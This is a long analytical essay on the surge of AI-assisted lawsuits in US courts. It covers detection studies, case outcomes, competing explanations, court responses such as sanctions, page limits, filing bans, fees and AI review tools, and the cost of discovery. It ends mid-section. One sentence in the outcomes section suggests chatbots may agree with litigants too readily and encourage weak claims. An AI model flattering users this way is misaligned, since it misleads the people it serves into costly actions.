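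Docket entries are a crude measure of work because a one-line scheduling order and a complaint with 200 pages of exhibits each count as one entry. The data therefore reveal little about how much material each filing gives a court to read. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that Patrick Schiltz, a federal judge in Minnesota, objected to this burden when he dismissed a pro se suit, writing that litigants cannot dump hundreds of pages on a court and expect it to sift through them.

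Cases with lawyers on both sides also became busier, by 23%. These cases had no self-represented opponents to cause the increase, and Shah and Levy think lawyers, too, are drafting faster with AI.

So far the courts have kept up. About the same proportion of pro se cases ends within 180 days as in 2015 to 2019, although the number ending that quickly has risen from about 2,000 to more than 4,000 for each quarter's filings. Cases with lawyers are not taking noticeably longer either. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) reports that Judge Braswell and many colleagues find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on, even if there are more of them. This may save some judges time on each case.

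The results of these quick cases have changed only slightly. Judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% after. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, and judgments against the self-represented party fell from 19% to 13%. Outright wins stayed below 1%.

Settlements rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter, so an estimated 500 of the roughly 2,000 additional cases settled, or one in four. That is slightly higher than the old rate of one in five, whereas an influx of hopeless claims should have lowered the rate. Still, a settlement doesn't prove that a claim was good. A defendant whose lawyer would charge $10,000 to get a case dismissed may prefer to pay the plaintiff $3,000, whatever the merits.

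### Detecting AI in court filings

Filing counts can't show who used AI, so all three studies also looked for signs of AI in the text of the filings. Shah and Levy drew 200 federal complaints at random from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector. It flagged 1% of complaints in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. With 200 complaints a year, the last figure could easily be five points too high or too low.

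The sample includes complaints by lawyers. It underrepresents complaints by self-represented people because it comes from a public archive where lawyers, journalists and researchers upload most of the documents. If self-represented people use AI more than lawyers do, the true share is higher than the share in the sample.

Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, so false alarms were rare. Missed cases are a greater worry, because nobody knows how many of the unflagged complaints from 2026 came from a chatbot. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested a later version of Pangram on mathematical proofs written by AI. Pangram caught only 32% of them when the text was extracted from PF files, as Shah and Levy had done with complaints. The detection rate may differ for legal prose, but the result suggests that 18% may be well below the true figure.

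Cohen-Sasson built a simpler measure and applied it to 12,842 pro se complaints in civil rights and other statutory cases. It combines three features common in AI writing: sentences of similar length, frequent use of certain words, and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT, so Cohen-Sasson subtracts the share of older complaints that score above the same threshold. That leaves 13.9% of free-form complaints and 4.3% of those on court forms, which have less room for a chatbot's prose.

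The best support for this measure is that the three features now occur together much more often. Before ChatGPT, 2.1% of freely written complaints scored high on all three, and afterwards 8.3% did. The paper also compares the measure with ChatGPT's user numbers, and the two rise together almost perfectly. That is weaker evidence, because any two things that grew steadily between 2023 and 2025 would also rise together.

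*Detection Objection*, a Stanford University team's study of complaints in four state courts, addresses the detection problem. As Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* explains, legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and a lot of standard wording, which gives a detector few cues. Detector companies may also not have trained their products on legal documents. In the team's test, one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same set of 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings.

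To find filings that AI had certainly helped to write, the researchers used a database of cases in which judges had caught parties citing nonexistent decisions. They combined nearly 1,000 of these filings with ordinary ones into a test set called PhantomDocket. A second tool, ScoreMix, uses a detector's scores to estimate how many filings resemble the ones with invented citations more closely than they resemble filings from before ChatGPT.

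By this method, the share of Santa Clara complaints with signs of AI rose from almost zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. San Francisco's share was also above a third, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that in Santa Clara, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026 among complaints by people without lawyers, while about a third of lawyers' complaints showed the same signs.

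These are probably the best estimates available, but they depend on filings that cite invented cases, which are unusual because the people who submit them have usually copied from a chatbot without checking. If someone used AI to plan a complaint and then rewrote it, the complaint would show fewer traces of AI, and the method may well miss it. The Stanford researchers call their estimates conservative and expect detection to get harder as AI companies train models to write more like people.

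Invented citations are a more reliable sign of AI use than writing style, but they appear in only a small minority of filings. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 filings that contained them, and the number has grown each year despite court sanctions. They are also hard to detect automatically. GPT-5, a 2025 model, caught 84% of the errors the researchers planted in excerpts from briefs, but its overall score implies that more than half of its flags were false positives.

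### How AI-flagged complaints fare

Cohen-Sasson is the only one of the three to compare results for complaints flagged for signs of AI with results for the rest. Among freely written complaints whose cases had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others. Flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered (47.8% compared with 39.0%). Yet the flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 for the others.

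The paper offers several explanations. A federal judge deciding whether to dismiss a complaint mainly considers whether its facts make the claim plausible, and citations do little to show that. AI may also lead people to file weaker cases, either because drafting is no longer an obstacle or because a chatbot agrees with them too readily.

Timing may account for part of the gap. AI use grew quickly, so flagged complaints are concentrated late in the period. A complaint from the spring of 2025 appears among the finished cases only if it ended within months, and cases that end so quickly are mostly dismissals. The unflagged complaints are older on average and have had more time to settle or reach judgment. Shah and Levy avoid this problem by including only cases they could follow for at least 180 days, and they find little change in results.

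The two findings are compatible in any case. If 14% of complaints are flagged and judges dismiss those 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one point. Shah and Levy could not have distinguished that increase from ordinary variation.

There is almost no evidence on win rates. Among cases that reached a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 3 of the 47 flagged cases (6.4%) and 28 of the 333 others (8.4%), a difference that one more win in a flagged case would have erased.

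### The case against blaming AI

Shah and Levy acknowledge that they have not proved that AI caused the increase. Everyone gained access to ChatGPT at once, so there is no group without it for comparison. They rely instead on the stability of the previous two decades, and find the break hard to explain unless AI played some part. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that even this goes further than the data allow.

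The response's main alternative explanation is economic hardship. Pro se filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT. Household debt then grew to $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and lower-income borrowers increasingly fell behind on their payments. People in that position get into legal disputes and can't afford a lawyer. The response adds that the split between simple and complex cases may really be a split between poor and rich, since people with modest incomes have disputes over consumer debt and foreclosure, while the average American patent holder earns $256,000. It also cites a precedent in Shah and Levy's own data, where pro se filings rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, around the last great financial crisis.

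The 2021 starting point is a weaker objection than it seems, because the rise in the pro se share from 12.5% in fiscal 2021 to 14.1% in 2022, in the case-level data, was a recovery from the pandemic to the 2019 level. The debt argument is weaker still, because a lender who sues a borrower makes the borrower a defendant, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. Hardship could still produce plaintiffs, such as people who sue a bank to stop a foreclosure.

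The precedent is also somewhat doubtful. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts, who shares the skepticism about AI, told Law360 Pulse that pro se filings also rose during that recession. But the federal court statistics in the article show an increase of nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, far less than 42%. Even the 42% is only about half of the gap between fiscal 2025 and the pre-AI average. Hardship probably explains some of the recent growth, but to explain most of it, its effect would have to be much stronger than it was after 2008.

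Georgetown Law also considers politics as a cause. The largest annual increase came in 2025, when the Trump administration was cutting back the agencies that sue on behalf of the public. By October, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or reversed 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new litigation. People whom these agencies might once have helped had to go to court themselves. This plausibly explains part of the increase of 10,000 pro se cases in fiscal 2025. It can't explain how the increase began, because the pro se share had already risen from 11.4% to 14.5% in fiscal 2024.

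Earlier research found that AI detectors wrongly flag people who write in a second language, and that paraphrasing AI text cut one detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. The single false alarm in 800 older complaints largely answers the first objection, at least for the kind of complaint in the archive. Paraphrasing would make Shah and Levy's estimate too low, because the detector would miss some AI text. The response also treats all 1,600 complaints as filed by self-represented litigants, but some were not.

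Finally, the response objects that Shah and Levy describe the new cases as a burden on courts, although their own figures show self-represented people losing less often and settling more. The improvement is smaller than the response suggests, because a dismissal is usually a defeat for the plaintiff too. Dismissals and losses together fell from about 79% of quick cases to 76%.

But Georgetown Law is right that a study of pro se litigants can overlook much larger filers. A few companies bring most debt collection suits, and they often win because the borrower never responds. These companies can use AI to file in bulk. Civil filings in state courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, according to Law360 Pulse's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. That is an increase of 1.2 million, compared with about 18,000 additional pro se cases in the federal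 courts. Contract disputes, the category that usually includes debt collection, drove the increase. But they were already driving growth in 2022, before most companies could have used ChatGPT, and the National Center for State Courts does not know whether AI is involved. *Detection Objection* can't show whether it is, because its California figures exclude debt collection.

### Unmet need or weak claims

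Even if AI caused most of the increase, the new lawsuits could be good claims that people used to give up for lack of a lawyer, or claims that were never worth bringing. The difference matters for equilibrium adjustment, because a court that restored the old number of filings could be shutting out good claims rather than bad ones.

Nan Zhong's lawsuits fit the idea of unmet need. Zhong, an engineering manager at Google, believed four universities had rejected his son because of race. He told Law360 Pulse that he approached about 80 lawyers and legal organizations, and none would take the case. He and his son wrote the complaints with AI in early 2025, and they have since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of them. The Vermont plaintiffs also had a definite grievance, since each was waiting for a decision the government owed them. Cohen-Sasson found that 79.4% of AI-flagged complaints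 came from people who had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70.2% of the others, so habitual litigants are not the main users.

Most of this need is among people who are not very poor. The share of pro se plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which lets people who can't afford the $405 filing fee sue without paying it in advance, fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. Total pro se filings grew so much that the number with a waiver still rose by roughly 30%, while the number without one rose by about 70%.

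The argument that more of the claims now being filed are weak rests mostly on the higher dismissal rate and on the loss of what Cohen-Sasson calls the friction filter, the effort of drafting a complaint. But that effort kept out good claims as well as weak ones.

James Tyminski, a defense lawyer, told Law360 Pulse about an Ohio case in which a woman filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he believes AI helped to write. The court struck most of them and then dismissed her case. Tyminski thought she would have recovered something with a lawyer. If there are many litigants like her, a high dismissal rate partly reflects good claims presented badly with AI's help, and stricter screening would cause more of those claims to fail.

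Court statistics cannot separate these possibilities, because the largest category of dismissal is "other", which includes both claims with no legal basis and claims a lawyer could have quickly repaired. Researchers could read the judges' orders and classify the dismissals themselves. They could also ask experienced lawyers to rate the strength of claims in complaints from 2019 and 2025 in the same kinds of case, without telling them the dates or results. If the later claims were equally strong, that would be strong evidence against a flood of weak ones. Settlement amounts would also help, since a payment far above the cost of defending the case is unlikely to be a nuisance payment, but the parties usually keep these amounts secret.

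Researchers can no longer withhold chatbots from a comparison group to test whether AI brings people to court who would otherwise have stayed away. But a court's self-help center could offer a good drafting tool to a randomly chosen half of its visitors and follow both halves for a few years. If the half with the tool sued more often and recovered correspondingly more money, the tool would be meeting a need. If they sued more often but recovered no more in total, the tool would mostly be adding weak claims or causing good ones to fail.

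## How courts respond to more filings

Judges have to deal with the additional lawsuits before anyone knows how many of them have merit. In *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (2025), Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, expects courts and legislatures to respond as they did to earlier surges, by changing the rules until the number of cases is manageable again. Arbel calls such rules legal thermostats. Judges who have more cases than they can handle tighten a rule until fewer arrive, much as a thermostat runs the heating until a room reaches the chosen temperature.

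Arbel presents this as a wider version of Kerr's equilibrium adjustment, in which judges try to preserve a balance between the police and the public. But the judges in Arbel's theory protect their own working hours, and they can do that while the balance between plaintiffs and defendants shifts substantially.

Some of his examples are procedural, such as the Lone Pine orders that judges issue in large cases about toxic chemicals. These orders require each plaintiff to produce early evidence of an injury and its cause or risk dismissal. Other thermostats change what a person has to prove. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that an employee who alleges retaliation under the main federal job discrimination law must show that a retaliatory motive was the decisive cause of the employer's action, not just one motive among several. The majority reasoned in part that an easier test could bring in frivolous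 claims and use up the courts' resources. Employees who could prove only a mixed motive therefore lost a right, partly because the Court was concerned about frivolous claims by others.

The number of cases a thermostat keeps out is harder to measure. US employees must take a discrimination complaint to a federal agency before they can sue. Arbel counts 474,220 such complaints from 2009 to 2017 and 17,270 lawsuits, or less than 4%, and cites another study that puts the share at 16%. On either figure, most complaints never reach a court, but the agency stage may not be the reason, because some employers settled and some employees would have given up anyway.

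Most thermostats work by demanding effort. Arbel compares them to proof of work, the puzzle that some blockchain networks make a computer solve before they accept its entries. A person who spends 20 hours on a complaint probably believes in it. If a chatbot does the work, courts can no longer learn anything about the claim from the effort, and those that rely on effort have to keep demanding more. Arbel thinks courts should instead use AI to handle more cases. He doubts they could hire enough judges. Even if the United States moved its entire $2.7 billion civil legal aid budget to the federal courts, their funding would rise by less than 30%, and the state courts, which hear far more cases, would get nothing.

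### Screening and deadlines

Federal judges must dismiss a case brought under a fee waiver once they find that it is frivolous or has no legal basis, without waiting for the defendant to respond. This duty applies to a shrinking share of pro se cases because fewer of the new plaintiffs have waivers. When a plaintiff pays the fee, the case usually continues until the defendant pays to seek a dismissal.

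Congress could extend screening to all plaintiffs, but a judge or clerk would then have to read every complaint closely at the start. AI also makes that reading less reliable. Arbel warns that a chatbot can turn a vague grievance into a polished complaint and may invent the facts that make it plausible. Screening can also miss claims that have merit. The Ohio plaintiff whose very long complaints the court struck may have had such a claim, but a quick reader probably would not have found it.

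A deadline is much easier to apply. Australia's Fair Work Commission, the national tribunal for workplace disputes, gives people 21 days to challenge a dismissal. In *Deysel v Electra Lift Co.* (2025), a man applied more than two years late with the help of ChatGPT, which had told him that his former employer had broken several laws. Deputy President Tony Slevin saw no basis for that advice and refused to extend the deadline. The man had also ignored ChatGPT's suggestion to talk to a lawyer or a union first. The Commission could reject the claim without a full hearing, but the employer still had to answer it. Deadlines will probably filter out fewer people over time, since chatbots can also tell people about the limit on the first day.

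### Sanctions and signatures

Courts have reacted most visibly to invented citations. By August 2026, a database kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin listed 497 US cases in which lawyers had relied on AI-invented material, according to a Florida appeals court in *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026). That month, a court in another Florida case found at least 46 such errors in one lawyer's filings. It fined him and referred him to the state bar, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. A California court also ordered a married couple who had no lawyer to pay their opponents' legal fees for an appeal because of fake authorities and quotations, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026).

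Sanctions punish people who didn't check their work, but only after a judge or opponent has checked it for them. Lawyers have a license to lose, so the threat should deter them more than it deters someone who files one lawsuit in a lifetime. Liu and colleagues found that the number of affected filings has kept growing, but AI use has grown too, and sanctions may still have prevented some errors. Sanctions do very little to reduce the volume of filings, since a person could file 50 meritless motions with perfect citations without risking this kind of penalty.

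Many judges also want litigants to disclose AI use when they file. In *In re: Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida requires a statement at the end of every filing, including those from people without lawyers. The filer must certify either that generative AI was not used or that a human checked whatever it wrote. Arbel calls disclosure rules hopeless because nobody can reliably detect a false statement and AI will soon be so common that disclosing it will be like disclosing the use of a search engine.

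The Florida Supreme Court took a different approach, which largely avoids this objection. Several of the state's trial courts had adopted their own disclosure rules. In May 2026 the Supreme Court barred state courts from imposing them and changed the rule on signatures instead (*In re: Representations by Signers of Filings*, 2026). Anyone who signs a filing, with or without legal training, now vouches that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited." Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The rule applies whether or not the signer used AI, so nobody has to prove that AI was used.

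The federal Tenth Circuit went further in November by requiring human review of every filing that uses AI, according to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026). The ABA Journal calls the requirement unprecedented. The Fifth Circuit proposed a similar requirement in 2023 but dropped it the next year. A committee that advises Pennsylvania's supreme court is considering a verification rule, according to *PA courts weigh AI verification rules for filers* (Couloumbis, 2026).

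National rule-makers have been slower. Their main AI project concerns evidence rather than filings. Overley (2026) reports in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* that an advisory panel postponed the project in May while studying a survey of nearly 1,000 judges. Officials are close to shelving it, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

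Another federal proposal may make filing easier for self-represented people, whose filings are already rising fast. The Judicial Conference's *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to Federal Rules and Forms* (2026) addresses whether they may file and serve documents through the courts' electronic system, which many federal courts reserve for lawyers. The Conference's rules committee approved publication unanimously, according to a later report by the Judicial Conference (2026). Wider access would also save clerks from scanning paper, so courts would need slightly less work to respond to each filing.

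### Eighty-two pages in Florida

These rules would have done little about a case that Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal decided in September 2026. Jaclyn Soroka, a family lawyer in a Broward County divorce, wanted the trial judge to step aside for bias and asked the appeals court to intervene. *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three judges refused, found the request late and frivolous, and wrote of "AI slop". They objected that the filings were too long and that parts of them made no sense, but did not at that stage accuse her of inventing any law.

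The judges gave Soroka ten days to explain, without help from AI, why they should not sanction her. She replied with 82 pages. Colliander (2026) reports in *Domstol sågade advokatens "AI-skräp"* that on October 21 the judges referred her to the Florida Bar, which disciplines lawyers. She told Law.com that she does not use AI to generate court filings, but the judges noted that her reply to them had avoided the question. They did not have to decide whether she had used AI, because a lawyer is responsible for anything she signs.

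One of Soroka's arguments illustrates the work of responding to a filing. She argued that the trial judge mocked her by mispronouncing her name, and she relied on misspellings in a draft transcript. The transcript misspelled her name nine times, but it also contained 61 misspellings of nine other people's names. An argument like hers takes a minute to make, but to answer it, somebody had to go through the transcript and count the misspellings.

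A page limit is the obvious remedy for this sort of filing. A clerk can apply it without judging the merits, and it would have helped here, since the court apparently set a deadline and banned AI but let her write 82 pages. Arbel considers length limits crude, partly because writing briefly takes time and partly because AI summarizes so well that people can easily comply. But easy compliance is an advantage here, because a limit saves the reader time however little effort the writer put in, and a chatbot that cuts 80 pages to 20 removes most of the hardship for people who can't write concisely.

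Page limits could save judges a lot of reading time. Gernot Kanduth, who heads Austria's association of judges, has described 400-page filings that AI writes very quickly. At two minutes a page, one of these takes more than 13 hours to read, and a 30-page limit would reduce that to one hour. Page limits do less to curb long exhibits, and they can't stop someone from filing every day. They may also hurt people whose cases are complicated, so judges need the power to allow exceptions.

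### A ban after 70 filings

The same appeals court dealt with frequent filings from one person, a disbarred lawyer with a fraud conviction. He had filed more than 70 documents in a trial court since April 2025, many of them written with AI. On November 18, the judges told the clerk to reject any further filings from him unless a lawyer in good standing signs them, according to *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026). The judges called abusive AI filing "a serious threat to the orderly administration of justice."

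Seventy documents in 19 months is fewer than four a month, and a busy law firm might file more than that in one contested case, so the court was probably reacting to their content as much as their number. In another case, a lawyer told Futurism about a couple who used AI to make as many as 12 filings in a day, nearly all asking for the same things. The court eventually dismissed their claims for good.

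The Fourth District has repeatedly used or threatened such bans. In May 2026 it imposed one on a self-represented man for misleading arguments and false citations, and rejected the idea that disability law entitled him to use AI (Perez, *Florida Panel Says ADA Doesn't Entitle Pro Se Filer To Use AI*, 2026). In July it ordered a woman to explain why she should not get one, after a brief full of what the judges called "legal double talk" (Mealey's, *Panel Affirms $65K Attorney Fee And Costs Award*, 2026).

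A court can't ban someone from filing without warning. In *Jones v. State* (2017), a Florida District Court of Appeal reversed a filing ban because the trial court had given the litigant no notice and no reasonable chance to respond. This requirement protects people from hasty orders, but it also means that each ban requires a small proceeding.

Bans affect fewer bystanders than any other measure because each applies to one person with a record of abusive filings. But requiring a lawyer's signature can shut that person out of court completely. Nan Zhong, the Google engineer, could not find a lawyer even though he was under no ban, and a litigant with a record of abuse would have an even harder time.

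People under a ban can also move to another court. A Florida appeals court barred a man from filing in one family case and, three months later, from filing anything in that court without a lawyer. He then filed repeatedly in the Florida Supreme Court. In 2026, that court sanctioned him as well. Bans don't address a broad increase in lawsuits either, because most of the AI-flagged complaints in Cohen-Sasson's sample came from newcomers, who have no history of abuse for a judge to act on.

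### What a higher fee would do

A fee applies to everyone from the first filing, and AI can't reduce it. In the first section's example of the choice model, AI lowered the smallest claim worth bringing from $4,000 to $1,800. If a court adds a fee f, self-representation is worthwhile only when v is at least [(1 − a)d + f] / πS. With the remaining effort at $360 and the chance of winning at 0.2, a fee of $440 brings the minimum back to $4,000.

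If AI made drafting effortless, the fee would have to be $800. This supports Arbel's warning that courts would need to keep adjusting fees, but only up to a point, because effort can't fall below zero. The fee would have to rise again if AI also improved people's chances of winning. If that chance were 0.3, the court would need to charge $1,200 to keep out claims under $4,000. It would be charging more because the claims had become better, which is hard to defend as a way of discouraging bad lawsuits.

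Fees deter small claims more than weak ones. Arbel mentions a housekeeper in Queens whose employers promised her $600 a week and paid $300. If this went on for five weeks, she would be owed $1,500. With an even chance of winning, her claim would be worth $750 on average, so she would not file if a $440 fee and $360 worth of effort brought the total cost to $800. Someone with a 1% chance of winning $100,000 would file, because that claim is worth $1,000 on average.

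Waivers protect the poorest plaintiffs, who would pay nothing and face the old limit of $1,800. A higher fee would fall mainly on people just above the waiver cutoff, and plaintiffs without waivers account for most of the recent growth. Unlike forms and long instructions, however, fees give the court money it could spend on handling cases.

### The precedent of 1996

Congress has tried most of these measures together on prisoners. Their lawsuits rose sharply in the early 1990s, and Senator Orrin Hatch complained of a justice system "overburdened by frivolous prisoner lawsuits." Under the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996, prisoners must complete the prison's own grievance procedure before they sue, and even those with no money must pay the full filing fee, though in installments. Judges screen their complaints at the start. After three dismissals for frivolous or legally baseless claims,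 a prisoner must pay the whole fee in advance, unless in imminent danger of serious injury. The Act also limits the fees a winning prisoner's lawyer can recover from the other side.

Filings fell quickly. Margo Schlanger, a law professor, reported in *Inmate Litigation* (2003) that prisoners filed 43% fewer federal civil rights cases in 2001 than at the 1995 peak. The number of people behind bars had grown by 23%, so the rate per prisoner fell by more than half. Procedural reforms rarely have such a clear effect.

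Schlanger and Giovanna Shay, another law professor, found in 2008 that courts dismissed a larger share of cases than before and that fewer cases settled. If the Act had mainly removed weak claims, the remaining ones should have done better. This doesn't prove that the missing claims were as good as the rest, because the Act also made filed cases harder to win. A prisoner who misses a step in the grievance procedure can lose a sound claim, and lawyers have less reason to take one on. But these results show no sign that the restrictions improved the quality of the caseload.

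The precedent is fairly close, since most prisoners also sue without a lawyer. But prisoners in the 1990s had to work through the grievance rules on their own, and someone with a chatbot could manage the paperwork much more easily. A similar law for the general public would therefore probably reduce filings by less, and its effect would depend more on the fee.

### Adding capacity: default judgments in Los Angeles

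Arbel would give judges AI tools that summarize documents and answer plain questions about them, such as whether a brief mentions a meeting in Switzerland. He suggests that judges treat such a tool like a diligent lawyer of average ability and check its answers whenever they matter. According to ACEDS's *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management*, some federal judges also prefer improving case management to restricting access.

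The Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, is a good test of this idea. When a creditor sues over a debt and the borrower never responds, the court can grant a default judgment, which lets the creditor collect without a trial. Only 6% of defendants in the court's debt cases respond, so the court's own review is often the only check on the creditor's claim. The court sends as many as 30,000 default judgment requests a year to staff for manual review. Staff lawyers have about four minutes per request to verify more than a dozen requirements in a file that averages about 55 pages.

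*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) first examined how well this worked. Trained law students reviewed 188 cases in which companies that buy old debts had won default judgments. Three students reviewed each case, and the majority decided. They found that 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that needed correction before judgment. The researchers estimate that Los Angeles alone may issue more than a thousand wrong judgments a year. The estimate is rough, because 4% of 188 is only about eight cases and the 30,000 requests behind it may include some from other kinds of creditor.

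The team then worked with the court's judges and lawyers on a tool called the Default Assistant. It checks seven requirements, including proof that the company owns the debt and that the last payment was recent enough. For each one, a language model looks for relevant quotations and tables in the file, verifies them, and then writes a recommendation. The researchers chose this order because earlier work had found fewer unsupported statements with it than when the model wrote the answer and its citations together. The reviewer sees the passages highlighted in the original document and makes the decision.

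In a controlled experiment, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without the tool. Those who had it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The tool helped most where reviewers had to search through many pages, reducing errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. Its accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers changed the defendants' names to suggest a different race or gender. The gains in a real court could be larger, because court staff have less time and fewer resources than the students had, but experienced staff lawyers may gain less than students.

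These results support Arbel's proposal, but the time saved is modest. A reviewer who spends 25.9% less time on each case can handle about 35% more cases in the same hours. Federal pro se cases in fiscal 2025 were 79% above their earlier average. The two figures come from different courts and different kinds of work, but a tool like this one could not handle such an increase alone. A person still has to read the evidence and decide, and better language models can reduce that time only to a limited extent.

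The choice of tool matters too. Worledge and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which highlighting the important passages of a complaint cut law students' working time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Models have improved much since then, but courts would be wise to test summaries before attaching one to every document, as Arbel suggests.

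Hiring more staff may also be more realistic than Arbel allows. At four minutes each, 30,000 requests take 2,000 hours a year, roughly the working time of one lawyer. The students who audited the cases needed 14.1 minutes per case, which would come to about 7,050 hours a year, and the assistant might reduce that to around 5,200. A court could therefore review every request carefully by hiring two more lawyers and using the assistant, or by hiring two or three more without it. This task doesn't require the massive funding that Arbel considers out of reach.

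Increasing a court's capacity doesn't reduce the burden on the opposing party. A defendant who faces 12 motions in a day must still pay a lawyer to answer them, even if the judge has an excellent assistant. Faster decisions may also encourage more people to sue, as the Vermont immigration cases suggest. But the Los Angeles tool has an advantage over every other response in this section, because it helps the court sort claims by whether the evidence supports them. Some of the court's judges are considering reading the hearsay rules more strictly, which would take longer without the tool.

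### Which instruments will spread

The table gives rough odds that each instrument will be clearly more common in US courts by the end of 2028 than in late 2026.

| Instrument | Odds of spreading | Who will feel it most |
|---|---|---|
| Signers must vouch for their citations | 90% | People who file without checking, especially those without lawyers |
| Filing bans on repeat litigants who use AI | 85% | Persistent self-represented litigants |
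| Tighter page limits | 65% | Anyone with a complicated case |
| AI-assisted review of routine cases | 60% | Debt buyers and other bulk filers |
| Compulsory disclosure of AI use | 30% | People who answer honestly |
| Higher fees meant to reduce filings | 15% | Plaintiffs just above the waiver cutoff |

The odds depend mostly on who has to act. Judges can impose bans on their own, and a court can rewrite its rule on signatures in a few months, as Florida's did. But Congress sets most of the federal filing fee, and few of its members would want to campaign on making lawsuits more expensive for ordinary people. Disclosure rules will probably decline as judges start to assume that everyone uses AI, though the Tenth Circuit's new rule is a reason not to put their odds lower.

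Together, the measures most likely to spread will mainly burden people without lawyers. A debt buyer that uses AI to file 10,000 suits a year can check its citations, keep within a page limit and pay every fee, and no judge will call it a vexatious litigant if its papers are in order. Of the six measures, only closer review of the evidence is likely to make it lose many cases.

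## Discovery: cheaper review and larger requests

In discovery the parties send demands to each other, not to the court, where page limits, fees and filing bans control what people send. A judge usually hears about the demands only when the parties disagree. One side might ask for every email about a canceled contract. The other side has to search its files, decide which documents are responsive (covered by the request), hold back privileged ones such as advice from its lawyers, and hand over the rest. In the United States the side that holds the documents normally pays for all this. Gelbach (2015), in *Can Simple Mechanism Design Results be Used to Implement the Proportionality Standard*, calls this a strong presumption.

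### How discovery costs affect settlement

*Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism* (Engstrom and Gelbach, 2021) describes two problems with this arrangement. The requesting side can push costs onto its opponent, and is restrained mainly by having to read whatever comes back. The responding side decides what is relevant to its opponent's case, although it would rather hand over as little as possible or bury the important pages among thousands of useless ones.

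The first problem affects settlements even if the parties never exchange a document. Suppose a small supplier sues a large company and has a 10% chance of winning $500,000, so the claim is worth $50,000 on average. Discovery would cost the company $200,000 and the supplier $20,000. Leaving other costs aside, the supplier should accept any offer above $30,000, and the company saves money by paying anything up to $250,000. If they settle at the midpoint, the company pays $140,000 for a claim worth $50,000. If AI cuts the company's discovery costs to $10,000, the most it should pay falls to $60,000 and the midpoint falls to $45,000.

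Few cases involve sums like these. In a 2009 Federal Judicial Center study that Engstrom and Gelbach cite, discovery typically cost about $3,000 for plaintiffs and $5,400 for defendants. Lawyers estimated it at 1.5% to 3.5% of the amount at stake in the median case, but a quarter to a third in the most expensive ones. In antitrust suits, discovery can account for two-thirds of litigation costs. Cheaper review should therefore change settlements most in a small number of large cases with many documents.

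### The proportionality rule

Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits discovery to information that is relevant, not privileged and proportional to the needs of the case. To decide what is proportional, a judge considers:

- how important the issues in the case are
- how much money is in dispute
- which side has better access to the information
- what resources each side has
- how much the discovery would help to resolve the issues
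- whether its burden or expense outweighs its likely benefit

AI mainly affects the last of these, because it lowers the expense. It may also increase the benefit, since a requesting party that can analyze a large collection will learn more from it.

The cost of review matters little when the claim is large enough. In an antitrust suit over coal shipping, five related companies sought more than $1.5 billion from two railroads and objected to a discovery request as disproportionate. The disputed work would have cost about $85,000, less than 0.01% of the claim, and the court rejected the objection, according to e-Discovery Team's *Judge Facciola's Successor, Judge Michael Harvey, Provides Excellent Proportionality Analysis* (2018). AI would make more difference in a $300,000 dispute if it cut the cost of review from $100,000 to $5,000.

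Rule 26(b)(2)(B) also excuses a party from searching electronic sources that are not reasonably accessible because of undue burden or cost, such as old backup tapes. If the other side objects, the party must prove the burden. The judge can still order the search for good cause and make the requesting side pay for some of it. AI will probably weaken this protection less than it weakens the general burden objection, because someone has to recover the data from a tape before any software can read it. Scanned pages and recordings are an exception, since AI can now turn them into searchable text cheaply.

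### Twenty times as many documents

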